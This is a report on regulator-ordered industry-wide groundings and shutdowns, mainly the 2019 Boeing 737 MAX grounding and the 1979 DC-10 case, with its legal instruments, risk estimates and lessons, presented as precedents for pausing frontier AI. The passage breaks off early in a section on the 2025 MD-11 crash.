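# Regulator-ordered industry-wide groundings and shutdowns as precedents for AI pauses

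## What an industry-wide halt is and how authorities order one

In an industry-wide halt, a public authority orders or induces every operator of a technology, or of one class of it, to stop, including operators that have had no accident. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2019 after two crashes. Japan's reactors all went out of service in the years after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and in 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended gene therapy trials at many institutions because children in a French trial had fallen ill. Most of the operators had seen nothing go wrong themselves, but the authorities feared a shared fault, meaning a defect that one accident reveals and that other operators' equipment or methods may also contain.

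These cases have drawn new interest because some people want governments to be able to stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared AI with aviation. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Özcan, found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines, while AI developers mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments.

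People use "AI pause" to mean a stop to training, internal use or release. A developer that stops training builds no new models but can keep selling its existing ones. A stop to internal use prevents the developer's staff and automated agents from using a finished model, for instance to write code for its successor. A stop to release keeps a model from customers and the public, but on its own it would do little to slow a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research.

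### What does not count

Regulators often act against a single firm or person. In its guidance *Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, the FDA says it may stop a study, or one study site, on credible evidence that the investigator has seriously broken the rules on trials or submitted false information. Other investigators testing similar drugs continue, because one investigator's misconduct is not evidence about their trials.

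In a product recall, a maker takes back or repairs units it has already sold, sometimes because a regulator orders it to. The recall covers only that maker's product, often only certain batches, and rival makers keep selling. The difference between a recall and an industry-wide halt is less clear in aviation, where a single manufacturer usually builds each aircraft type. A grounding still counts as an industry-wide halt because it applies to the users, and every airline that flies the type must stop flying it, however good its own record.

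Infrastructure failures can also halt an industry. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. According to the FAA's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the agency's telecommunications network, disrupting radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. Investigators found the excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been deploying a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

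L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sold the device that officials had singled out, said the device had worked as configured. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The ground stop was the second nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The first, in January 2023, also followed the failure of an FAA computer system.

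The ground stop held back far more aircraft than grounding any single type could, but the FAA had not found a fault in any aircraft. Medical, law enforcement and military flights continued throughout, which would have made little sense if the aircraft themselves had been the concern. Airlines did not have to inspect or change anything before flying again. One step in the repair did resemble a true halt on a very small scale. After disabling the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began, the FAA disabled it on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

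A cap on traffic is another kind of order. In 2025 the Department of Transportation issued an *Emergency Order establishing operating limitations on the use of navigable airspace*, which required certain airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The order applied to many operators at once and had a safety purpose, but it limited traffic without making any finding about the safety of particular aircraft.

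### The parts of a halt

Seven things need to be established in each case, starting with the trigger, which is the event or finding that leads an authority to act, such as a crash, a patient's death or an error an engineer discovers in old design calculations. The decider is whoever has the power to order the stop and uses it. The first mover is the authority or operator that stops first, which may be a foreign regulator or an airline with no power over anyone else.

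The scope of a halt covers which machines, trials or sites must stop and any exceptions the authority allows, such as a flight without passengers to a repair base. The legal instrument is the power the authority uses to order the halt. Cost includes the money that operators and their customers lose, and any harm from what people use instead of the halted technology.

The last element is the exit condition, which is what someone must show or change before the authority lifts the halt. An authority acting in a hurry seldom knows the fault yet, so it can't specify which repair it would accept. In its emergency order against the 737 MAX, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA set no technical test and promised only to lift the ban once an emergency no longer required it.

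### The legal instruments

An emergency order is the quickest of the FAA's powers. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Regulations and orders*, the FAA's Administrator need only be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action. The Administrator may then issue an order at once, with or without notice, and bypass the usual procedures for federal rules, though the agency must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The power dates from a 1958 Act, which referred to orders that were "just and reasonable" and essential to air safety. When Congress recodified the law in 1994, the drafters dropped those words as surplus. Courts provide some check after an order is issued, because a person with a substantial interest in it has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

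An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type, and it requires more proof. Under the FAA's rules (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the agency must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop" in other products of the same design. The second finding makes a shared fault part of the legal test. An operator that ignores a directive breaks the law again on every flight. Operators may propose a different fix, but it must provide an acceptable level of safety and the responsible FAA manager must approve it. Airworthiness directives are not unique to the United States. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* quotes a definition with the same two conditions from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

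An authority can issue an emergency order first and a directive later, when it knows what needs fixing, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* withdrew the emergency ban for the existing US fleet once a 2020 directive replaced it. The directive required corrective action before further flight.

A nuclear reactor needs a licence to operate, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop one by suspending or modifying its licence. In *Security Orders and Requirements*, the NRC says the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives it broad power to do whatever it deems necessary to protect health or to minimise danger to life or property. Under the procedure in eCFR's *Orders*, it may act on "potentially hazardous conditions" without alleging a violation, so a halt can include plants with clean records.

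Normally the plant's owner gets 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. If the Commission finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, the order takes effect immediately and the hearing comes later. The owner can ask a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and NRC staff must then persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence. But the officer cannot suspend the order while considering the request. Even a ruling for the owner has no effect until the Commission acts on it, so in practice the reactor stays shut while the owner contests the order.

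The FDA halts trials by issuing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to a trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, to delay a proposed study or suspend a running one. For trials at Phase 1, the earliest stage of testing in people, the grounds in the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* include "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" and investigators who lack the necessary training. During a hold on a running trial, no new patients may join and receive the drug, and patients already in the trial must stop taking it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. A class-wide hold is a set of holds that the agency places together on all trials that share a method, regardless of who runs them.

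Termination is the permanent counterpart of a hold. The sponsor must end every study under the application and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies. Under the termination rules in the eCFR, the FDA must usually propose termination and let the sponsor respond, and it generally tries informal talks or a hold first.

A legislature can suspend an activity without findings of this kind by passing a statutory moratorium, a law that halts the activity for a limited time. Lawmakers need a majority and a constitution that permits the law. Passing a law takes time, though, and governments have sometimes announced a moratorium without one. They must then rely on powers in existing law and use them properly. Courts rejected two such halts, one on deepwater drilling in the United States and one on Germany's oldest reactors.

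Governments can also stop an activity by refusing to fund it, as US officials did in 2014 when they paused funding for some risky pathogen research. A funding pause requires no proof of danger, because the funder mainly has to follow its own grant terms and budget law. However, it does not legally bind laboratories that rely on private or foreign money.

An official can informally ask operators to stop without meeting any legal test. Operators may refuse, but they may comply if they need the official's goodwill for their next licence or expect the public to punish a refusal. A request gives a court little to review and may not include written conditions for ending the halt, which suits the authority better than an operator who wants to restart. NRC procedure includes an intermediate option, in which the plant's owner consents to an order in writing. The owner gives up the right to a hearing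 and to court review, and the order is as binding as one issued after a hearing.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority usually has to decide on a halt before it knows whether the technology is dangerous, so it may halt a safe technology or fail to halt a dangerous one.

In 1979 the FAA grounded every McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after the crash of American Airlines flight 191. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* recounts that investigators traced the crash to a faulty maintenance procedure, and that the FAA lifted the grounding after a month, once they had cleared the design. Whether the grounding was a mistake is arguable, because nobody could have cleared the design when the FAA ordered it, and a maintenance procedure can also be a shared fault if several airlines use it. Forty years later, two days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell,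 said the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but he grounded it the next day.

Failing to halt is usually a more visible error than halting needlessly. A crash has identifiable victims, and an official investigation looks for its cause, so people can trace deaths back to a decision not to act. The harm from a needless halt is spread across many people and is partly hypothetical. In the statistics, a patient whom a suspended trial would have cured looks like anyone else who died of the disease. It is also hard to check whether a halt was justified, because a grounded aircraft can neither crash nor build up a record of safe flying. Officials who expect blame mostly for visible deaths therefore have a reason to halt too readily once a first accident is in the news, but probably less reason to act before one.

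Halts can also be conspicuous, particularly when they strand people. After the November 2026 ground stop, a Senate panel scheduled a hearing titled "Preventing the Next Ground Stop" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

The legal test affects which of these errors is more likely. If an Administrator's opinion or a potentially hazardous condition is enough, the authority can act quickly but will sometimes stop a safe machine. The findings required for an airworthiness directive take longer to establish, and aircraft keep flying while engineers work on those findings unless the authority has another power in the meantime. US aviation and nuclear law both allow officials to order a stop first and hear objections later, but neither requires them to do so. Elwell had full emergency power on the day he saw no basis for using it.

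## The worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The type had carried passengers for only 17 months. The FAA could have grounded it then, more than four months before the rest of the world did, but let it keep flying. The decision mattered far outside the United States because the US was the aircraft's state of design, the country whose authority certified the type and whose judgment other countries normally follow.

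Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding pilots what to do if the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, started moving when it shouldn't. The directive did not require any changes to the aircraft. The FAA had already concluded that the permanent remedy was a design change, according to written answers to Congress from Stephen Dickson, who later led the agency. Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on that change.

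### How the software failed

The fault lay in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight-control software. Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the sensor showed a dangerously steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

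On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor gave a high reading when the angle was normal. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one, so one faulty sensor could activate it. It could also activate again after the pilots had counteracted it. The crew had little chance of recognising the problem, because Boeing, with the FAA's approval, had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual.

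Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and FAA guidance assumed they would react in four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told its customers or the FAA about the test.

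### The forecast of more crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA staff estimated what would happen if nobody fixed MCAS. They assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly when it activated by mistake. Even with the November directive in force, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying over 30 years, so the projection amounts to about one crash every two years. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December, and the MAX stayed in service.

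The lifetime total makes this decision look more reckless than it was, given the numbers the FAA had. The agency expected a fix by July 2019, and Boeing had not yet built most of those 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly over the whole fleet and 30 years, the 15 crashes come to about one per 9,600 aircraft-years (one aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year). Between the Lion Air crash and the next one, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and completed roughly 110 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a second crash in that time was a little over 1%.

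The second crash could have been bad luck, but more likely the estimate was much too low, and the most obvious explanation is the assumption about pilots.

The committee never learned which senior officials had known about the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details. When they suggested that the agency had decided the changes to MCAS could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." He explained that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues called the Lion Air crash a "one-off" when they briefed the committee's chair about it.

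### From the second crash to the US order

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its other MAXs. Cayman Airways, which had no connection with either accident, did the same.

China was the first country to order a halt. On Monday 11 March, less than 24 hours after the crash, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) told Chinese airlines to stop flying the type by 6 p.m., as The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max* reported. The order covered 96 aircraft, about a quarter of the type's worldwide fleet. The CAAC reasoned that the accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both aircraft were new and had crashed during take-off, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Indonesia announced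 a halt starting on Tuesday, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019).

That same Monday the FAA sent foreign authorities a notice supporting the type's continued airworthiness. The FAA acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the crash with Lion Air's, but said the investigation had just begun and it had no data to act on. A follow-up issued nine days later, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), confirms that the notice also described the changes Boeing was making to the flight controls because of the first crash. Nobody had yet installed those changes when the FAA vouched for the aircraft.

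On Tuesday 12 March, the authorities that usually follow the FAA broke with it. Australia and Singapore suspended flights. Britain closed its airspace to the MAX, and Ireland stopped all MAX flights to, from or over the country from 3 p.m. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed at 19:00 UTC with two orders. An airworthiness directive stopped all MAX operations in Europe, and a safety directive barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the EU. EASA did not need US cooperation for either order, because an authority can close its own airspace to an aircraft that another country still considers safe.

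At 6:10 that evening in Washington, Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said in a statement that the agency saw no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one. Hong Kong, Lebanon and Thailand joined the bans overnight (Fortune, 2019).

On Wednesday 13 March Canada barred the MAX. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited data that suggested similarities between the two crashes, though he conceded that the data was inconclusive. Bahrami later told committee staff that Boeing had asked the FAA for an urgent call that morning, on which Boeing staff overlaid the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft and pointed out how similar they were.

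Boeing also reported that investigators at the crash site had found a flap actuator, part of the mechanism that moves the wing flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so the software could have been active. When Boeing's staff asked Bahrami what he was going to do, he told them the FAA would get back to them. He then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

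The FAA grounded the MAX at 3 p.m. Its order applied to US airlines wherever they flew and to anyone flying the type in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. The FAA cited the wreckage and newly refined satellite data, which pointed to "the possibility of a shared cause". This was well short of proof and similar to what Garneau had said a few hours earlier.

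### Precaution in Europe, data in Washington

European regulators were open about how little they knew. EASA called its suspension a precaution and said it was "too early to draw any conclusions as to the cause". Britain's regulator said it acted because it lacked information from the flight recorders, according to Katz, Jasper and García Pérez (2019). The IAA (2019), Ireland's aviation authority, gave the same reason and added that the loss of two MAXs within months was unprecedented.

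The FAA also lacked the recorder data but drew the opposite conclusion. "We don't make decisions about grounding aircraft ... without actionable data," Elwell said in a 13 March interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). The Ethiopian flight had crossed an area without radar coverage. The first satellite data on its path was raw and very incomplete, and specialists had to enhance it before anyone could properly compare the two flights.

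The regulators disagreed mostly about what to do while the crashes were still being investigated. Europe grounded the aircraft until the crashes could be explained, while the United States let it fly unless evidence emerged linking them. US law didn't require this approach, since Elwell could have used his emergency power to ground the aircraft at any point.

One argument for the FAA's approach is that new aircraft sometimes crash for unrelated reasons, so officials who ground a type after every suspicious coincidence will often be wrong. John Cox, a retired airline pilot and accident investigator, argued in an op-ed that the FAA was right to wait because it was not at all clear that the accidents had the same cause. American Airlines' pilots' union said on 12 March that it remained confident in the MAX. American's aircraft had extra cockpit displays related to the software, which the union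 considered an additional layer of warning.

But the FAA knew more than Ireland and the other European regulators, who had only the two crashes and the apparent similarity between them to go on. The FAA also knew that MCAS had helped cause the first crash, that every MAX still carried the unmodified software, and that in December its own staff had forecast more accidents. A second crash soon after take-off should therefore have counted for more with the FAA than with anyone else, and a properly data-driven approach would have taken the December forecast into account.

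### What the inspector general found

In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported on how the FAA had reached its decision. Individual engineers had recommended grounding the MAX while the investigation continued, because they saw similarities between the crashes. Officials at headquarters and at the FAA's Seattle certification office chose to wait for better data. Some of them were frustrated that foreign authorities were acting without anything to link the two accidents, according to Shepardson in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*.

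In a preliminary analysis dated 12 March, an engineer estimated that the risk to the MAX fleet was over 13 times the level in the FAA's guidelines. An FAA official noted at the time that this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, and that the agency had only "a matter of days" to implement a fix.

The 25% chance of a crash within 60 days implies a chance of about 0.5% a day, assuming the risk is the same each day (solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.75 gives p ≈ 0.0048). Over the three days between the Ethiopian crash and the US order, the chance of another crash comes to 1 − 0.75^(3/60), or about 1.4%. If a crash would kill 157 people, the number on board the Ethiopian flight, the expected number of deaths over those three days is about two.

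This probably overstates what the American delay risked. By Tuesday evening much of the world's fleet was already grounded, and only 74 of the 387 aircraft were registered in the United States. If the 25% referred to the worldwide fleet and the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft flying, the American aircraft accounted for a risk of about 0.1% a day. The engineer wrote the draft a day before the grounding, so nobody had those numbers when the three days began.

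The Ethiopian authorities had the contents of the flight recorders by 20 March. If every regulator had waited for them and let the whole fleet keep flying, the risk of another crash during the ten-day wait would have been nearly 5%.

The draft is weak evidence on its own. The engineer never finished it and no manager reviewed it, because the detailed flight data was missing. Wallace reported in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that competing data suggested the two crashes did not involve the same system. Any estimate that relies on two accidents will also be very uncertain.

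Still, even if the true risk had been a fifth of the engineer's draft estimate, it would have been more than double the guideline. A brief halt would also have cost the airlines little. American used the MAX for 85 of its 6,700 departures, and United for about 40 flights a day. But officials could not promise that a halt would be brief.

The inspector general found that the FAA's decision to wait for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", but that those processes were outdated and the agency had not trained its engineers consistently in using them. The FAA also lacked data on how pilots react to unusual events, which was the weak point of the December forecast. The National Academy of Sciences criticised the same risk method for shortcomings in training and expertise, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

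The inspector general made seven recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The first on HSToday's list was that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, such as grounding a fleet. Another was that it use international data when appropriate.

### Boeing and the White House

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump on Tuesday 12 March, after Trump tweeted that aircraft were becoming "far too complex to fly". Boeing confirmed that Muilenburg had told Trump the MAX was safe, but would not say more about the call.

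There is little evidence that the call delayed the grounding. The order came the next day, and the inspector general's account of the wait focuses on the missing data. Boeing's influence over the information the FAA received is clearer. Boeing presented the comparison of the two flights that persuaded Bahrami, so the FAA relied on the company with the most to lose for evidence against its own aircraft. In this case Boeing handed over the evidence promptly. It then recommended suspending the whole global fleet "out of an abundance of caution", while insisting that it had full confidence in the MAX.

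By then Boeing had little left to protect by resisting a US grounding. Its shares had lost $30 billion in value on Monday and Tuesday, and most of its foreign customers could no longer fly the aircraft. The share price rose slightly on Wednesday, the day the US grounded the plane.

Trump announced the decision at the White House before the FAA had published its statement. "All of those planes are grounded, effective immediately," he said. Elwell maintained that he had made the decision himself and had consulted the president and the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, because of its magnitude. Elwell signed the legal order, and Bahrami's account supports him. But when a president announces a safety order, outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator was free to decide otherwise.

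### China's motives

China and the United States were in a trade war in March 2019, and many people saw the CAAC's order as part of it. China had usually followed the FAA, and by acting first it showed that it no longer had to. Gulf Times suggested that China's role might give it more leverage in the trade talks. Chinese airlines took about a third of all 737 deliveries, so Boeing could not ignore the CAAC.

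The CAAC also had ordinary safety reasons for the grounding. According to The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*, it had questioned Boeing and US officials after the Lion Air crash, and Chinese officials and pilots complained of months of equivocation in response. China had more MAXs in service than the United States did, so it had more to fear from a third crash, and it had an exceptionally good recent safety record to defend. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737 MAX Groundings Break Protocol And New Ground* also interpreted the order as a signal, though not about trade.

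Safety concerns alone seem enough to explain the timing of China's grounding. Within two days Australia, Britain and the EU had done the same, and none of them was trying to win a trade war with Washington. The CAAC's decision made theirs easier, because a regulator that moves second is much less likely to look foolish. Trade and politics probably had more to do with how long the Chinese ban lasted.

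### Twenty months on the ground

At a meeting in November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that the software fix might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, two years after that meeting and 20 months after issuing it. Part of the delay came from problems that investigators found once they started examining the aircraft closely, several of which seemed unrelated to the crashes.

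Under the final requirements, listed in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, airlines had to make four changes before carrying passengers again. They installed new flight-control software to prevent MCAS from activating by mistake, and new display software to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. They also adopted revised crew procedures and rerouted some wiring to the stabiliser so that the aircraft would fully meet FAA standards for keeping wires apart. Each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a flight to show that it was ready for service.

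The FAA grounded the MAX because two crashes might have shared a cause, and before lifting the order it also required fixes for faults over which it would not have grounded an aircraft. These fixes made the MAX safer, but Boeing could not have planned for them because the March 2019 order set no technical test for returning the aircraft to service.

The FAA normally delegates much of its certification work to Boeing staff, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, but it checked the compliance of the MAX's design changes itself. The Senate Commerce Committee still found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, an issue that had come up in Boeing's test in 2012.

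The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. They also led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, which limits how much certification work the FAA can delegate and requires closer oversight of the manufacturers' staff who do it. Boeing and the FAA had argued that the original certification complied with the rules. The House committee concluded that the rules needed to change, since an aircraft that met all of them had crashed twice in five months. Even with the law in place, the FAA grounded the MAX 9 version in 2024 over a separate fault.

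Other authorities decided for themselves when to let the MAX return. On the first day of its ban, the CAAC said it would wait until it could confirm that effective safety measures were in place, and it demanded assurances from both Boeing and the FAA. It kept the ban after American passengers were flying on the MAX again. The South China Morning Post reported that, according to a Chinese official, test flights would begin only after Boeing had properly addressed China's major safety concerns.

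In 2021 Boeing expected the 737 MAX to be approved everywhere by the end of June. *Boeing 737 MAX's return to China remains up in the air* cited people familiar with the talks who said regulatory and political obstacles would delay a Chinese decision for months beyond that. It also reported that China's aviation authorities did "not trust traditional certification authorities". The FAA could end its own grounding, but it could no longer count on other countries to accept its judgment that the aircraft was safe.

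## Other aircraft groundings: DC-10, 787, MAX 9 and MD-11

Foreign regulators had also broken with the FAA in 1979, but that time they thought it was too cautious. European authorities let their grounded McDonnell Douglas DC-10s fly again more than three weeks before the FAA did.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off during takeoff from Chicago, along with the pylon that held it to the wing. This cut hydraulic and electrical lines. The slats on the left wing, which provide extra lift at low speed, then retracted. The crew slowed down, as pilots normally do after losing an engine, not knowing that the left wing would now stall at a higher speed. The aircraft rolled and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

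The FAA reacted in stages, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus 2023), a history of the agency in those years. On 28 May, after investigators had found a broken bolt, the FAA ordered the eight US airlines that flew the DC-10 to inspect the pylons on their 138 aircraft by midnight or stop flying them. The inspections turned up loose and damaged parts, so the agency ordered more thorough checks, which airlines had to repeat at least every ten days, with the aircraft flying in between. A third order, on 4 June, covered aircraft whose pylons mechanics had removed and refitted.

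The Airline Passengers Association wanted DC-10s grounded until the FAA knew why the engine had come off. The association had about 50,000 members, though Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* described it as a highly commercial company that sold flight insurance and baggage tags. Judge George Hart, of the federal district court in Washington, refused because a grounding would have an "absolutely tremendous" effect on travellers. On 5 June a second judge, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the FAA to ground the aircraft that night. He reasoned that passengers might suffer irreparable damage, while "all the airlines lose is money".

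Robinson suspended his order at 9:30 that evening, before the FAA had carried it out, so that government lawyers could argue against it the next day. At about 11 p.m. FAA officials learned of cracks in American Airlines DC-10s that had already passed inspection. They telephoned the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, in London, and he agreed that they had to ground the fleet. Early on 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, its approval of the design. At the hearing that morning the FAA dropped its objection to Robinson's order.

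The lawsuit came before the suspension but probably did not cause it. The FAA had spent 5 June opposing the judge, and its officials changed their minds within hours of hearing about the new cracks. The suit may still have saved time, because the agency had already begun planning how to carry out a grounding.

McDonnell Douglas called the suspension "extreme and unwarranted". On 15 June it appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes and also heard such appeals. A judge opened the hearing on 2 July, but during the lunch break the board told him to stop it. The FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July, so the manufacturer never got a ruling.

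### What the DC-10 investigators found

Unlike the 2019 order against the 737 MAX, Bond's order included a condition for ending the grounding. The DC-10 would stay grounded until the FAA could establish that it met the certification standards for airliners. The review involved three teams, one of which grew to over 1,000 people, many of them from the manufacturer and the airlines.

Investigators traced the Chicago crash to a shortcut in maintenance. McDonnell Douglas told airlines to take the engine off the pylon before taking the pylon off the wing. American and Continental instead used a forklift to remove both together, and a misalignment of a fraction of an inch could crack the mounting. The cracks that persuaded Bond had seemed different because officials wrongly believed no forklift had been involved. According to the D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v.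 Langhorne Bond* (1981), the FAA later concluded that maintenance had caused those cracks as well.

So the decisive evidence for the grounding was partly misread, but that doesn't mean the grounding was needless. Two airlines had used the forklift method, and a United Airlines DC-10 had pylon damage that apparently had another cause. The FAA's teams found loose, failed or missing fasteners on 31 aircraft, along with gaps in the safety analysis McDonnell Douglas had submitted for the original certification. In *NTSB's American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA*, the board attributed the engine's separation to improper maintenance. The board's full findings, which Kraus quotes, also list the vulnerable pylon and slat designs as contributing causes. The Regulatory Review's summary, which says investigators cleared the design, is therefore somewhat too favorable to the aircraft.

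Airlines had to make further inspections and changes to the stall-warning system before flying again, and then keep inspecting the pylons at set intervals. McDonnell Douglas did not finish its full study of the pylon's strength, which contained over 5,000 pages of calculations, until January 1980, six months after the aircraft resumed carrying passengers. The FAA fined American $500,000 and Continental $100,000 over the forklift method, and McDonnell Douglas $300,000 over quality control.

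Members of Congress had attacked Bond for letting unsafe aircraft fly between the early inspections, and the airlines' supporters attacked him for overreacting. He said grounding the DC-10 was the second-hardest decision he had ever made, and that "the hardest was to lift that grounding."

### British Caledonian v. Bond

Later on 6 June 1979, the FAA also barred foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace. Many foreign governments had suspended the aircraft too, but they did not wait for the FAA to finish its work before lifting their suspensions. On 18 June, representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines met in Zurich and approved a special inspection programme, with three FAA officials observing. Britain let its DC-10s fly again the next day, and other European countries did the same. The United States allowed these aircraft to fly over its territory but not to land. On 25 June it rejected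 a European request to lift the ban. Two days later the airline British Caledonian went to court, followed by Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair.

Foreign airlines that challenged the FAA's ban on their DC-10s won in 1981. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires each country to accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's standards meet an international minimum. The FAA had never alleged that European standards fell short. Its lawyers relied instead on an article that lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. The D.C. Circuit held that this article lets a country keep out all aircraft when conditions on the ground make flying dangerous or intrusive, but does not cover doubts about one type of aircraft. The court wrote that the government "must grasp that nettle" if it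 wanted to accuse a foreign regulator of laxity.

The court ruled two years after the June 1979 ban, too late to help anyone who had been unable to fly to New York. It decided the case anyway because the FAA still claimed the same power and another short ban could expire before a court reviewed it.

The court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Britain and the EU did in March 2019, when they closed their airspace to the 737 MAX while the United States still maintained it was safe. Under the court's reading of the treaty, they would first have had to find fault with American standards. But an American ruling doesn't bind European authorities, and their conflict with Washington lasted only about a day. By the time the FAA barred foreign MAXs too, few governments still considered the aircraft safe, so few had a reason to object.

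### The 787 and the MAX 9

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one operated by Japan Airlines and the other by All Nippon Airways. Both airlines stopped flying the 787 before the FAA ordered anyone to. According to The Regulatory Review, the FAA's emergency directive then required operators to "demonstrate to the Federal Aviation Administration that the batteries are safe". The agency took more than three months to approve a modified battery system.

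Investigators never settled what had started the 787's battery failures. Boeing made a battery fire survivable by adding insulation between the cells and enclosing the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted this, so in practice Boeing could end the grounding by protecting the aircraft from the consequences of a fault without explaining its cause. If the agency had insisted on a root cause, the 787 might have stayed grounded for years. But this approach only works when engineers understand a hazard's worst effects, and a burning battery in a box is easier to test than most hazards.

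The MAX 9 case was simpler. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. Nobody died. Alaska grounded its MAX 9s that night, and within a day the FAA grounded MAX 9s fitted with the plug, while those with a working exit door in the same place could keep flying. Inspectors knew where to look, and airlines began returning aircraft to service about three weeks later, after checking the plugs and their fastenings using an FAA-approved method.

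### The MD-11 in 2025 and 2026

The MD-11 is an enlarged successor to the DC-10, and by 2025 only cargo airlines flew it. On 4 November 2025 the left engine and pylon came off a UPS MD-11 during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

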